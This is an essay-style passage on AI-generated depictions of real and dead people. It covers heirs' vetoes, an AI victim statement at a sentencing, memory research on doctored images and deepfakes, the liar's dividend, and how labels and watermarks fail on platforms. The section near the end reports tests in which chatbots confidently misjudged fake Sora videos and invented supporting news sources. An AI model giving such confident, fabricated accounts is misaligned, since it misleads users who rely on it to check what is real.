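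A dictator's heirs would be worse judges of how he is depicted. In 2009 Stalin's grandson, Yevgeny Dzhugashvili, sued the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* over an article about Stalin's responsibility for mass killings. He lost in Moscow, and the European Court of Human Rights later rejected his complaint. Execution lists with Stalin's signature survive. Under OpenAI's rule for estates, however, a request from someone in Dzhugashvili's position might have stopped Sora from showing Stalin signing one, and the descendants of the people listed would have had no say.

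A veto is easiest to justify for a private person who became famous because of a crime. Two boys murdered two-year-old James Bulger near Liverpool in 1993. In 2025 his mother, Denise Fergus, condemned AI videos in which a likeness of him described his own killing. The public may have an interest in how the case was handled, but it learns nothing from a speech invented for him.

Yet existing rights often give families like this the least help. California protects a dead person's likeness only if it had commercial value when the person died or gained it because of the death, and relatives might have to prove this. Many dead people have no well-known or well-funded estate to speak for them, as the deepfake expert Henry Ajder pointed out in BBC comments quoted by Hoodline (2025). The closest relative may also be the wrong person to ask, because some victims are killed by a husband or parent.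 A developer can't investigate whether a widower who sends a request killed his wife.

Together these cases suggest that heirs should have less control over depictions of people who held more public power. Stalin's signing of an execution list is part of the history of millions of people, so his heirs should have little say in how it is shown. James Bulger's family should control almost any depiction of him. King falls between them because his marches are public history, but a video of him robbing a grocery store doesn't help anyone understand the civil rights movement.

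### The statement of Chris Pelkey

In one case, a dead man's relatives made the depiction themselves. Chris Pelkey, an army veteran, died in a road-rage shooting in Chandler, Arizona, in November 2021. A jury convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter. At his sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a generated video in which Pelkey appeared to address Horcasitas.

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words, and her husband and a friend made the video using photographs and recordings of Pelkey. The generated Pelkey tells the court that he is an AI version of the real man. He then tells Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that he believes in forgiveness. Wales said she was not ready to forgive Horcasitas herself, but had tried to write what her brother would have said.

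The court treated the video as a victim impact statement, in which victims or their relatives tell the judge how a crime affected them. The video played no part in deciding guilt. Judge Todd Lang said he loved it and heard forgiveness in it. He also said that the family had asked for the maximum sentence, but the Pelkey in the video had not. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested.

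The defence filed a notice of appeal. Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, said a higher court might consider whether the judge had relied improperly on the video. We can't tell from the sentence whether the video affected it, since the generated Pelkey spoke of forgiveness but did not ask for a shorter or longer term. But Lang spoke as if he had learned something about Pelkey's wishes, rather than what Pelkey's sister believed they were.

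The video was about as careful as a family's depiction can be. Wales knew her brother well, disclosed what the video was, and had him express a forgiveness that she did not yet feel herself. But a different relative could have written an angry speech, and the video would have looked just as much like Pelkey. Relatives can give permission for a depiction, but their permission doesn't make it accurate. If Wales had instead read out a letter saying that her brother would probably have forgiven Horcasitas, the judge would have heard the same message and known that it was uncertain.

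### Opt-in, opt-out or no veto

A model could follow an opt-in rule and depict only people who have agreed. This works well for private living people, who gain nothing from a stranger's video of them and may lose a job over it. But it works badly for politicians, because a mayor could refuse to appear in a satire or in a reconstruction of a council meeting she chaired. Applied to the dead, the rule would either prohibit depicting Lincoln or leave the decision to heirs nobody can identify. It also depends on checking consent, and OpenAI's cameo recordings were a better check than the later reliance on a promise from whoever uploaded a photograph.

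An opt-out rule, which OpenAI also offers public figures for images in ChatGPT, lets the history teacher work without asking anyone for permission. Its main fault is that people can object only after the damage is done. Rosenberg argues in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that Sora's approach left individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse that OpenAI could have prevented. Blocking new videos of King also did not remove copies that people had already downloaded. And the rule gives more protection to people whose heirs are well organised. King's estate got a complete block within weeks, while a murdered child's mother might not know whom to write to.

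If nobody had a veto, heirs like Stalin's grandson couldn't block the work of historians and satirists. Biography already works roughly this way, since nobody needs a family's permission to write about a dead politician. But a biography doesn't look like a recording of its subject. Without a veto, Fergus could only appeal to the developer's kindness, and a living person could object only after a video had done enough damage to support a lawsuit.

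All three rules treat a person as either available or unavailable for depiction. It would be better if the answer also depended on the scene. Living private people should be depicted only if they opt in. Nobody should be able to veto a clearly labelled scene of a public figure's documented public acts. Heirs could be allowed to block invented scenes for a limited period, perhaps a few decades, but the dead person's own instructions would take priority.

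This arrangement is harder for a model to follow, because it would have to tell documented acts from invented ones and would sometimes get it wrong. Some clips don't require that judgement. A developer can refuse to show King making monkey noises because it is a racist caricature, and it can apply the same rule to a man whose family never complains.

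## Do realistic reenactments change what people remember?

The judge who sentenced Chris Pelkey's killer knew he was watching a generated video, yet he spoke as if he had learned something about the dead man's wishes. A reenactment could have a longer-lasting effect if viewers remember the scene but forget that somebody made it up. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake for decades and have good evidence that pictures can change what people recall about real events. They have weaker evidence that realistic video does this more effectively than words, and they know much less about how such video affects a whole society's view of the past.

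### How people lose track of where an image came from

In October 1992 a cargo plane crashed into a block of flats in Amsterdam. Television showed the fire and the rescue work, but nobody had filmed the crash. The following year, the Dutch psychologists Hans Crombag, Willem Wagenaar and Peter van Koppen asked 193 people whether they had seen the television film of the plane hitting the building, and 55% said they had. In a second group, made up of law students, 66% said they had, and many of them answered questions about details such as the angle at which the plane hit.

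These people had probably pictured the crash while following the news, and later mistook that mental image for footage they had seen. *False memories of fabricated political events* (Frenda, Knowles and colleagues, 2013) summarises the usual explanation, the source-monitoring framework. When a scene comes to mind, people decide, quickly and often unconsciously, whether they saw it, imagined it or heard about it, based on how vivid, detailed and familiar it feels. This usually works because real experiences tend to leave more detail than imagined ones.

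Photorealistic reenactments make detail a less reliable sign that a memory comes from a real event, because a model can invent the detail. Someone who watched a generated clip of Elizabeth II shouting at Margaret Thatcher might later remember the curtains and the Queen's tone of voice correctly but forget that a model made the clip. Those details would normally suggest real footage, so the viewer could mistake the clip for a recording.

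A generated clip of Vesuvius erupting can change what viewers believe happened at Pompeii, or make them think they once saw better evidence of it than they did, but it won't make them remember being there. Psychologists often call all three effects false memory, although a mistaken belief about Pompeii is much more ordinary than a memory of something that never happened to you.

### Doctored photographs of public events

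In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) altered photographs of two protests. They added large crowds to both sides of the famous picture of a man facing a line of tanks near Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989, and they added police officers and aggressive-looking demonstrators to a picture of a peaceful anti-war march in Rome in 2003. They showed 187 Italian students either the original or the altered version of each picture, then asked them to answer questions from memory.

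Students who saw the altered Beijing picture gave higher estimates of the number of people there. The Rome picture had a larger effect. *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, a set of teaching notes on the experiment, reports that 67% of students who saw the altered version said people had been injured, compared with 34% of those who saw the original. The researchers repeated the test with 112 people aged 50 to 84, bringing the total to 299 participants, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007). The older people who saw the altered Rome picture were also less willing to join a similar protest.

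It isn't certain that anyone's memory changed. A student who knew little about the march and had just seen a picture of police among angry demonstrators could sensibly guess that somebody got hurt. But that guess still leaves the student with a false belief about a real march, and such beliefs can apparently discourage people from marching.

Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash tested nearly 600 people in Britain with pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay and the 2011 wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton. The altered versions included protesters and extra police. Across three experiments, the type of picture significantly affected answers to 8 of 28 questions, whereas Sacchi and her colleagues had found significant effects in 16 of 27 tests. The most consistent effect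 was that people overestimated the share of spectators who were protesters, which is what the altered pictures directly showed.

Nash also made some of the fakes deliberately bad. In one, people and objects were the wrong size and a police motorcycle had no front wheel. These pictures changed people's estimates roughly as much as the convincing ones did, and so did a convincing one with a written disclaimer. People therefore don't have to believe a picture for it to affect them. Nash suggests that the picture made the idea of unrest feel familiar, or reminded people of protests they had seen elsewhere. For generated scenes, this means that spotting a fake may not be enough to undo its effect.

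In the largest experiment, in 2010, 5,269 readers of the online magazine *Slate* looked at captioned photographs of three real political events and one of five invented ones. The invented events included Barack Obama shaking hands with the Iranian president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and George W. Bush entertaining a baseball player at his ranch while New Orleans was flooded after Hurricane Katrina. Half the readers said they remembered the invented event, and 27% said they remembered seeing it. One supporter of the politician John Edwards recalled having "cringed a little" at a remark that Edwards never made.

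After *Slate* told readers that one of the four events was false and asked them to pick it out, about a quarter of the whole sample had remembered the false event and still couldn't identify it. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to remember seeing Obama's handshake, and liberals were more likely to remember Bush's holiday. But only 285 of the readers called themselves conservative, so each invented event had fewer than sixty conservative viewers on average.

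Frenda and colleagues did not test the captions without the pictures, so the experiment can't show how much the pictures contributed. One of the five events suggests that the captions contributed a lot. It paired a genuine photograph of Vice President Dick Cheney glaring at Edwards during their 2004 debate with a false caption about what they had said. Of the readers who saw it, 65% remembered the invented exchange, a higher rate than for three of the four doctored pictures. This event was also the easiest to believe, because the two men really had discussed in that debate the caption's subject, the sexuality of Cheney's daughter.

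### History films in the classroom

*Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, a 2009 paper by the psychologist Andrew Butler and his colleagues, describes two experiments on how history films affect students' memory of what they read. Students read short, accurate texts and watched clips of about five minutes from history films. Each clip agreed with the text on one fact and contradicted it on another. A week later, the researchers tested the students on what the texts had said. The two experiments used 108 students and nine films, according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*.

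The clips helped when they were accurate. *Historical movies help students learn*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that students recalled about 50% more of the facts that appeared in both film and text than they did after reading the text alone. When the two conflicted, students gave the film's version up to half the time. One clip, from *Glory*, showed most of the 54th Massachusetts as former slaves, an error McPherson had criticised. Jarrett's *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history* (2009) reports that students were often confident in their wrong answers and that some said they had read them in the text. This is a clear case of source confusion, since the text gave the correct version.

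Before each clip, some students heard a general warning that popular films contain mistakes, but it did not help. Others heard a specific warning about the mistake in the clip they were about to see, and this removed most or all of the effect. Specific warnings probably work because they give students a second fact to remember, while students given a general warning have to find the error themselves.

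Errors in films are hard to spot. In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* (Umanath, Butler and Marsh, 2012), students who were told to watch for inaccuracies picked up just as much misinformation as without the warning, and some repeated errors they had spotted. Students made far fewer mistakes when the researchers told them what the errors were.

Correcting people afterwards can therefore work. Higham (2017) found the same in experiments on misleading information about an event, though a general warning was not enough and only one that identified the affected questions removed the effect. But *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* found that people still relied on retracted information to some extent after detailed warnings. Butler also told Live Science that people might forget the warning over time and still remember the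 error, and nobody tested the film students after more than a week.

The teacher can still use the clip. If the generated eruption agrees with the lesson, the pupils will probably remember the lesson better. If the street has the wrong kind of roof, the teacher should point out that specific error, because a general warning that AI makes mistakes is likely to do little. But the teacher has to know about the error first, and nobody has checked a newly generated clip for errors, as historians have had years to do with *Glory*.

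### Photographs edited with AI

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), one of the first experiments on AI photo editing, tested whether edited pictures could distort people's memories of the originals. Two hundred Americans looked at 24 ordinary photographs, including a wedding, a political meeting and melting ice, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Next, one group saw the same photographs again. A second saw them with half edited by AI, for example to add a military vehicle or remove the meltwater. A third saw five-second videos that a model had made from the original photographs, and a fourth saw videos made from the edited ones. All four groups then answered questions about the photographs they had seen first.

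| What people saw second | Wrong answers about the 12 test pictures | Average confidence in wrong answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 19% | 4.5 |
| Videos made from the same photographs | 24% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 31% | 5.0 |
| Videos made from edited photographs | 39% | 5.4 |

People who saw videos of the edited photographs made about twice as many errors as people who saw the originals again, and were more confident in those errors. The editing seems to have mattered more than the movement. Videos of unedited photographs did not significantly increase errors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also report no significant difference in errors between people who saw the edited photographs and people who saw videos made from them, though the video group gave fewer correct answers.

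Memory is poor anyway. In the first row, people who saw nothing false still got about a fifth of the questions wrong. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory, so the false memories counted in all four groups must include some bad guesses. Every group also saw a label calling the second set enhanced, so the experiment can't show whether the label helped.

Participants mixed up the genuine and edited photographs even though they had seen the genuine ones only a few minutes earlier. People who come across a generated scene online have often never seen a genuine photograph of the event, so they have no correct memory for the scene to distort, but they also have nothing to check it against.

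People increasingly make such edits to their own pictures. For *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people in Australia edit personal photographs with AI and then interviewed them. The participants cared more about matching how an event had felt than about accuracy. They changed the surroundings freely but thought it was wrong to alter anything tied to a person's identity. The study did not test their memories, but the earlier experiment by Pataranutaporn's team suggests that editing the surroundings can distort memory. When the team edited backgrounds, weather or time of day and turned the results into video, errors about those details rose from about 10% to 33%.

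### Is video worse than words?

The best evidence against special fears about deepfakes comes from Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Face/Off*. They asked 436 people about remakes of well-known films, some real and some invented. The invented ones included *The Matrix* with Will Smith and *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. Participants read a short description of each film and also watched a clip for half of them. The clips of invented remakes were fan-made deepfakes.

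On average, 49% of participants falsely remembered an invented film remake, and watching a deepfake clip made no significant difference compared with only reading about it. For *The Shining*, 40% of those who saw the clip remembered the remake, as did 39% of those who only read about it. For *The Matrix*, the figures were 39% and 45%.

The 49% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Murphy and colleagues counted people as remembering a film even if they said only that they had heard of it. The highest rate was for a supposed *Captain Marvel* remake starring Charlize Theron, and some of those participants were probably thinking of the real *Captain Marvel*, which had come out a few years earlier. But the same definition applied to both text and video, so it doesn't explain why their rates were the same.

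Murphy's team cites an older experiment in which researchers tried to persuade adults that they had taken a hot-air balloon ride as children. A false story produced memories of the ride in 80% of people, compared with 50% for a doctored photograph. One explanation is that a story makes people imagine the scene using details from their own lives, which later feel like memories. A photograph leaves less to imagine because it supplies the details.

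Video was clearly more persuasive in other experiments. In a 2010 study that Murphy's team describes, people took part in a gambling task and later heard that the person beside them had cheated. Those who saw a doctored video of the cheating were three times as likely to sign a statement saying they had witnessed it as those who only heard that a video existed. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, lists two experiments in which people found misinformation more credible as a deepfake than as text.

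These results are compatible if video adds most when people have reason to doubt what they are told. People have little reason to question a remake of *The Matrix*, so a sentence is enough to convince them. Many would want evidence before signing a statement that accuses another person. If that is right, a generated clip of a mayor taking a bribe is more dangerous than a written rumour about it, while a generated clip of a Roman market may mislead people no more than an inaccurate paragraph about one.

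The experiments also don't measure how many people a clip reaches. They compare a video's effect on each viewer with a text's effect on each reader, but far more people may watch a ten-second video than read a description of the same scene. A clip could therefore mislead more people in total even if it misled each viewer no more than text would.

### From one person's memory to a group's

Beginning in the 1920s, the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs argued that people remember as members of groups. In his example, someone walks through London with an architect, a historian and a painter, who each point out different things. When that person later walks there alone, they still notice what their companions taught them to see. In this tradition, collective memory is the shared picture of the past that a group maintains through images, stories, teaching and ritual. Individual members hold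 the memories, which are similar because the members draw on the same materials.

Halbwachs also studied how Christians decided where in the Holy Land the events of the Gospels had taken place. Over the centuries, they assigned events to particular hills and buildings based on what they already believed, often long after the events. The stories then felt more real to pilgrims who had stood at those sites. Generated scenes could have a similar effect, because a model turns people's expectations about the past into something that looks real, and viewers may take the result as confirmation.

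Alison Landsberg, an American historian of film and memory, argued in *Prosthetic Memory* (2004) that films and museums can give people deeply felt memories of events they never lived through. She called these memories prosthetic because, like an artificial limb, they come from outside but become part of the person and are useful to them. *Schindler's List*, for example, may affect what viewers feel about refugees, or how they vote, much as an experience of their own would, even though they know they were never in the Kraków ghetto. Landsberg thought this was mostly a good thing because it lets people care about the history of groups they don't belong to.

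This theory is supported by close study of films and museums, not by tests of audiences. There is some evidence that films become part of a shared picture of the past. The education researcher Sam Wineburg and his colleagues interviewed teenagers and parents from 15 American families about the Vietnam War, and found that both generations kept bringing up *Forrest Gump* (1994), a comedy that inserts its invented hero into real newsreels. William Hirst and colleagues repeatedly surveyed Americans about the attacks of 11 September 2001. People who had seen Michael Moore's documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which shows President Bush in a Florida classroom that morning, were better at remembering where Bush had been.

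Moore's film improved people's memories because the footage was real. Both studies concern films that millions of people watched, about events that people kept discussing for years. A generated clip may reach a few thousand people who scroll past it, and thousands of clips may show the same event differently. Pataranutaporn's team suggests that altered pictures of protests could gradually reshape how a society remembers a movement, which is possible but extrapolates from 200 people who answered questions a few minutes after seeing photographs.

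### Fake photographs of the Holocaust

In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial warned about Facebook pages that were posting generated portraits of Holocaust victims. One showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and named her as Hannelore Kaufmann, aged 13, from Berlin, but there was no such victim. The BBC traced some of these posts to people whom Facebook paid when their posts became popular. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), a study of how AI applications represent wartime atrocities in Ukraine, also describes generated history flooding social media, including fake photographs of concentration camp victims.

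Someone who believes Hannelore Kaufmann was real has still learned, correctly, that the Nazis murdered Jewish children from Berlin. The memorial's objection is easier to understand given that its archive already holds tens of thousands of photographs that the camp authorities took of real prisoners, with their names. Any of those prisoners could have had the attention that an invented girl received. The fakes also give Holocaust deniers a real example of fraud to cite.

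There is good evidence that people are making and sharing such pictures, but not that the pictures have changed how many people believe the Holocaust happened or what they know about it. No one has shown how often generated scenes replace archive photographs, either. In one striking case, in September 2023, the first result in a Google image search for "tank man" was a generated selfie of the protester in front of the tanks. Google could correct that result because the real photograph is so famous. Archivists worry more about obscure events, because few people would notice if the same thing happened with a little-known strike or flood.

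Generated scenes can also look like better evidence than real photographs. In August 1944, prisoners whom the SS forced to work at the gas chambers of Birkenau secretly took four photographs, and the Polish resistance smuggled out the film. Two of the pictures show bodies burning in the open air, photographed from inside a dark doorway. Another is tilted and shows mostly trees. For decades, editors cropped out the doorway so that readers could see the scene more clearly. The French philosopher Georges Didi-Huberman objected that this removed the evidence of the danger the photographer was in. A model asked for the same scene would probably produce a sharp, well-framed picture, but that picture would contain no evidence of what happened.

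Laboratory studies support the worry about false certainty, at least for individuals. In Pataranutaporn's experiment, people were most confident in their errors after watching videos of edited photographs. Strange, Garry and colleagues found that photographs led people to remember false news events immediately and with confidence. Nash cites experiments in which people were more likely to believe a trivia claim if it came with a related photograph, even though the photograph was not evidence for the claim. None of these studies shows how long the extra confidence lasts, or whether it persists after a conversation with someone who knows the facts.

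### Drawing attention to neglected history

Realistic scenes can also make people aware of little-known events, even ones that were photographed. In 1921 a white mob in Tulsa, Oklahoma, killed many Black residents and burned down their neighbourhood. Photographs of the destruction survive, but American schools barely mentioned the massacre for decades. In October 2019 the HBO superhero series *Watchmen* opened with a reenactment of it. Many viewers said they had never heard of the massacre, and internet searches for it rose sharply.

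A docudrama may have had an even larger effect in West Germany. About 20 million people there watched at least part of the American series *Holocaust* in January 1979, and thousands telephoned the broadcaster, some to talk about what they had seen or done in the war. The survivor and writer Elie Wiesel had called the series untrue and offensive. Later that year, the West German parliament abolished the time limit for prosecuting murder, which allowed trials of Nazi killers to continue. Politicians had already been debating the change, so the series can't have been the only cause, but it evidently helped to start a public conversation that documentaries had not.

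These cases are better evidence about groups than most of the warnings are, because they involve millions of viewers and things people actually did. But they also involve expensive television that a whole country watched at once. A teacher's generated clip of the Long March can't do that, though Butler's students did find a text more interesting after watching a related film. *High-Risk Memories?* suggests that AI could also help the public and researchers work through historical material. This would be most valuable for events with few surviving pictures, where an invented picture is also hard to correct.

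A scene that interests people in an event can also lead them to records of it. Viewers who searched for Tulsa found photographs, survivors' testimony and the names of the dead. A generated clip could do the same if it came with links to such sources. People who see the invented portraits on Facebook have no real person to look up.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also cause people to reject real pictures. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can escape blame by calling it fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this problem the liar's dividend, and Rini had the same fear about recordings. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit had been made with AI. Thousands of people had been there, and many had filmed it.

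The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they presented written reports or videos of real scandals involving politicians. Some participants then read a response in which the politician called the story misinformation. Others read an apology or saw no response.

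Politicians who claimed a written report was fake kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, and some of the extra support came from people outside their own party. The claim was largely ineffective against video. It did not reduce people's general trust in the media in either case.

This is the strongest evidence on the liar's dividend, and it goes against the most common version of the fear, which is about real footage. But the researchers ran the experiments before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence. Participants probably trusted the videos because they thought videos were hard to fake, and people have less reason to think so now. The finding about text may therefore be a better guide to the future of video than the finding about video, but only a new experiment could settle that.

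Exposure to deepfakes may also make people more distrustful in general. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* includes one study in which deepfakes made people trust news on social media less, and another in which they changed how people saw genuine information about a public figure. This kind of distrust can arise without a politician encouraging it, and it is partly reasonable, because people who see more fakes ought to be more careful.

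No experiment has yet tested whether generated depictions of history make people doubt genuine historical photographs. The concern seems weakest for events like the Holocaust, where camp records, trial testimony, physical remains and the perpetrators' confessions all support the photographs, so someone who calls one picture fake must still explain the other evidence. A phone video of police beating a man in an empty street last week may have nothing else to support it, and the officers would have a strong motive to say that a model made it.

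## Do labels and watermarks keep viewers from being misled?

No existing system puts a mark that nobody can remove on every generated video. If one did, police officers caught on a phone video could not dismiss the footage as AI, because it would have no mark. The big commercial developers mark much of what their models produce, but the marks often disappear before a clip reaches its viewers. Many people who do see a warning still believe what they watched.

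### How marks work and how they get lost

A developer can put a visible label in the picture, as OpenAI did with the small logo that moved around the frame of Sora videos. Other companies soon offered free tools that erased the logo, according to *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. A logo that stays in one corner is even easier to remove, because anyone can crop it out. A social media platform can also show a label beneath a post, but that label isn't part of the video, so it is lost if someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

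C2PA provenance data is a record attached to the file. When a model finishes a clip, the developer's software records facts such as which tool made it and when. The software also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes, and signs the record with a secret key. Other software can then check who signed the record and whether the clip still matches it.

The signature makes the C2PA record hard to forge but doesn't keep it attached to the file. A screenshot or screen recording is a new file with no record, and some platforms discard the record when they compress an upload. A clip without one could therefore be real or generated. Even if the record is intact, the clip may be inaccurate, because the record covers how the file was made, not whether the events it shows happened, such as Elizabeth II shouting at Margaret Thatcher.

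Google's hidden watermark, SynthID, is a pattern of changes across an image that are too faint for people to notice but that a detector can find. The detector can usually still find the pattern after the image is cropped or compressed, but heavy editing can weaken it until the detector's result is uncertain.

Hidden watermarks help only people who think to check for them and have the right detector. Chomnalez and Marchl gave Google's chatbot Gemini five images from Google's own Nano Banana Pro model without their visible marks, and it recognised all five as AI-generated. But Google told them it could verify only content from its own AI. OpenAI's use of SynthID, Google's watermark, may eventually let one detector cover more of what people see.

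Because these marks fail in different ways, they work better together. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) concludes that no single technique is enough for most content that people can share online. Companies that sign the code agree to use both digitally signed data and a hidden watermark, so that one may survive if a platform or user destroys the other.

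### Warnings reduce belief but don't remove it

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a case much like that of the mayor and the envelope. In one experiment, 275 Americans watched a minute of video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Some saw real footage of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

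Before watching the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this particular video was a deepfake. Another experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The table gives the share of people who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
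|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real footage | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real footage | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In the control group, 10.4% judged Carter guilty because of the video, so the specific warning removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. Disbelief in the warning doesn't fully explain the remaining effect, because 21 of the 47 people who read either warning and concluded that the bribery deepfake was fake still relied on it to find Carter guilty.

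The set-up may explain some of the result. Carter doesn't exist, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may therefore have treated the confession as part of a story rather than as evidence about a real man. The groups in the table also had only 34 to 60 people each.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most of them then watched a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. A specific warning made viewers less sure of the politician's guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video did.

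In the second of these experiments, some participants also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voiceover removed only about half of the video's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves a gap in people's understanding of what happened, which they fill with the fake account because they have no other. If so, a label should work better when it also tells viewers what is known.

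*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) is more encouraging. Participants remembered with high accuracy which statements came from videos labelled as deepfakes. But a video can still influence people who remember that it is fake, as Carter's case suggests. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the bad feeling did fade within a week.

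The wording of a label also matters. In late 2023, for *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with images that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be both generated and misleading. Some posts had a small banner below the image. In the first experiment, a banner reading "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations. That would move someone from 50th place to about 44th in a group of 100 people ranked from least to most convinced.

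The word "manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much, by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, labeling the image as AI-generated with a warning that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The plain "AI-generated" label did not significantly change whether people said they would share the post.

All of these effects are modest. Some participants said they had not noticed the banner at first, whereas Clark and Lewandowsky showed their warning before the video began. The stronger wording is also harder to apply. A developer can automatically attach "AI-generated" to everything the model makes, because it is always true. But whether an image is misleading depends on what happened and on what the user's caption claims, and the developer often knows neither.

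### Why a missing label can mislead

Labelling some generated content can make the rest look authentic. Suppose a platform shows someone 100 clips, of which 20 are generated, and labels seven of those. A viewer who assumes that the platform labels every fake will trust all 93 unlabelled clips, even though 13 of them, about one in seven, are generated.

Wittenberg and colleagues warn about this effect, which they call "implied authenticity", but did not measure it. Spearing and colleagues cite evidence that labelling some false content can make people believe the false content left unlabelled. They also cite studies in which warnings about AI made people distrust both true and false content. In the table above, too, a general warning that deepfakes exist reduced the share of people who relied on the real footage of Carter from 89.7% to 82.1%, and a false warning that the footage was a deepfake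 reduced it to 65.8%.

Both effects could occur at once, in different viewers or on different platforms. Someone who trusts the labels may accept an unlabelled fake, while someone who has seen many warnings may dismiss a real recording of police violence. Labelling more of the synthetic videos would help with the misplaced trust but not necessarily with the cynicism. Vague notices that any video might be fake could add to that cynicism, which is a reason to avoid them.

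### What happens on the platforms

In 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a fake video with C2PA data to several platforms. According to the AI Incident Database, none of them kept the data or let users see it. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers had to click to find it.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test that autumn. It published 516 posts containing generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.

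Some of these failures happened because companies use different formats. Meta AI puts a tag in an image's ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA, according to *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) by IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. IPTC found that Instagram seems to read the tag but not C2PA, while LinkedIn reads C2PA but not the tag. Pinterest reads both but missed Google's version of C2PA. An image from ChatGPT could therefore reach Instagram with its C2PA data intact and still get no label.

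Viewers who find no label may ask a chatbot whether a video is real. In January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl tested chatbots on 20 Sora videos that supported false claims. They asked each chatbot 40 questions, two per video, about whether the video was real and whether it was AI-generated.

| Chatbot | Failures with the Sora logo | Failures after removal of the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
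| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

These rates include refusals to answer. Including them is fair because a refusal leaves the user without the answer they needed, but it makes the chatbots sound more confidently wrong than they sometimes were. Still, many answers were confident. ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. Grok attributed another video, which had a Sora logo, to "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests.

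Platforms can also decide not to label a video they know about. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another person reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed their reports. When the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, raised the case, Meta decided that the video broke no rules and did not need an AI label.

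On 17 September 2026, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video. A majority found it was hate speech against refugees. A majority also thought that, if it had not been hate speech, it should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred a milder label. Another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta in practice leaves so much AI content unlabelled.

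The Oversight Board also criticised Meta's general approach, describing its rules as "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (quoted in Bell (2026), *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). Earlier in the year, the Board had asked for separate rules on AI content in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. The European fact-checkers' network, EFCSN (2026), made a related complaint in a comment on a fake video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar. It argued that Meta should label content whenever it might reasonably mislead a significant part of the public, not only when the risk is especially high.

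*Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a stricter policy that Meta announced on 2 December 2026. Facebook and Instagram will require labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and will show a post to fewer people if they detect that its label is missing. The policy exempts obviously unreal content. It depends on Meta detecting unlabeled AI-generated content, and it is too new for anyone to know how well Meta will enforce it.

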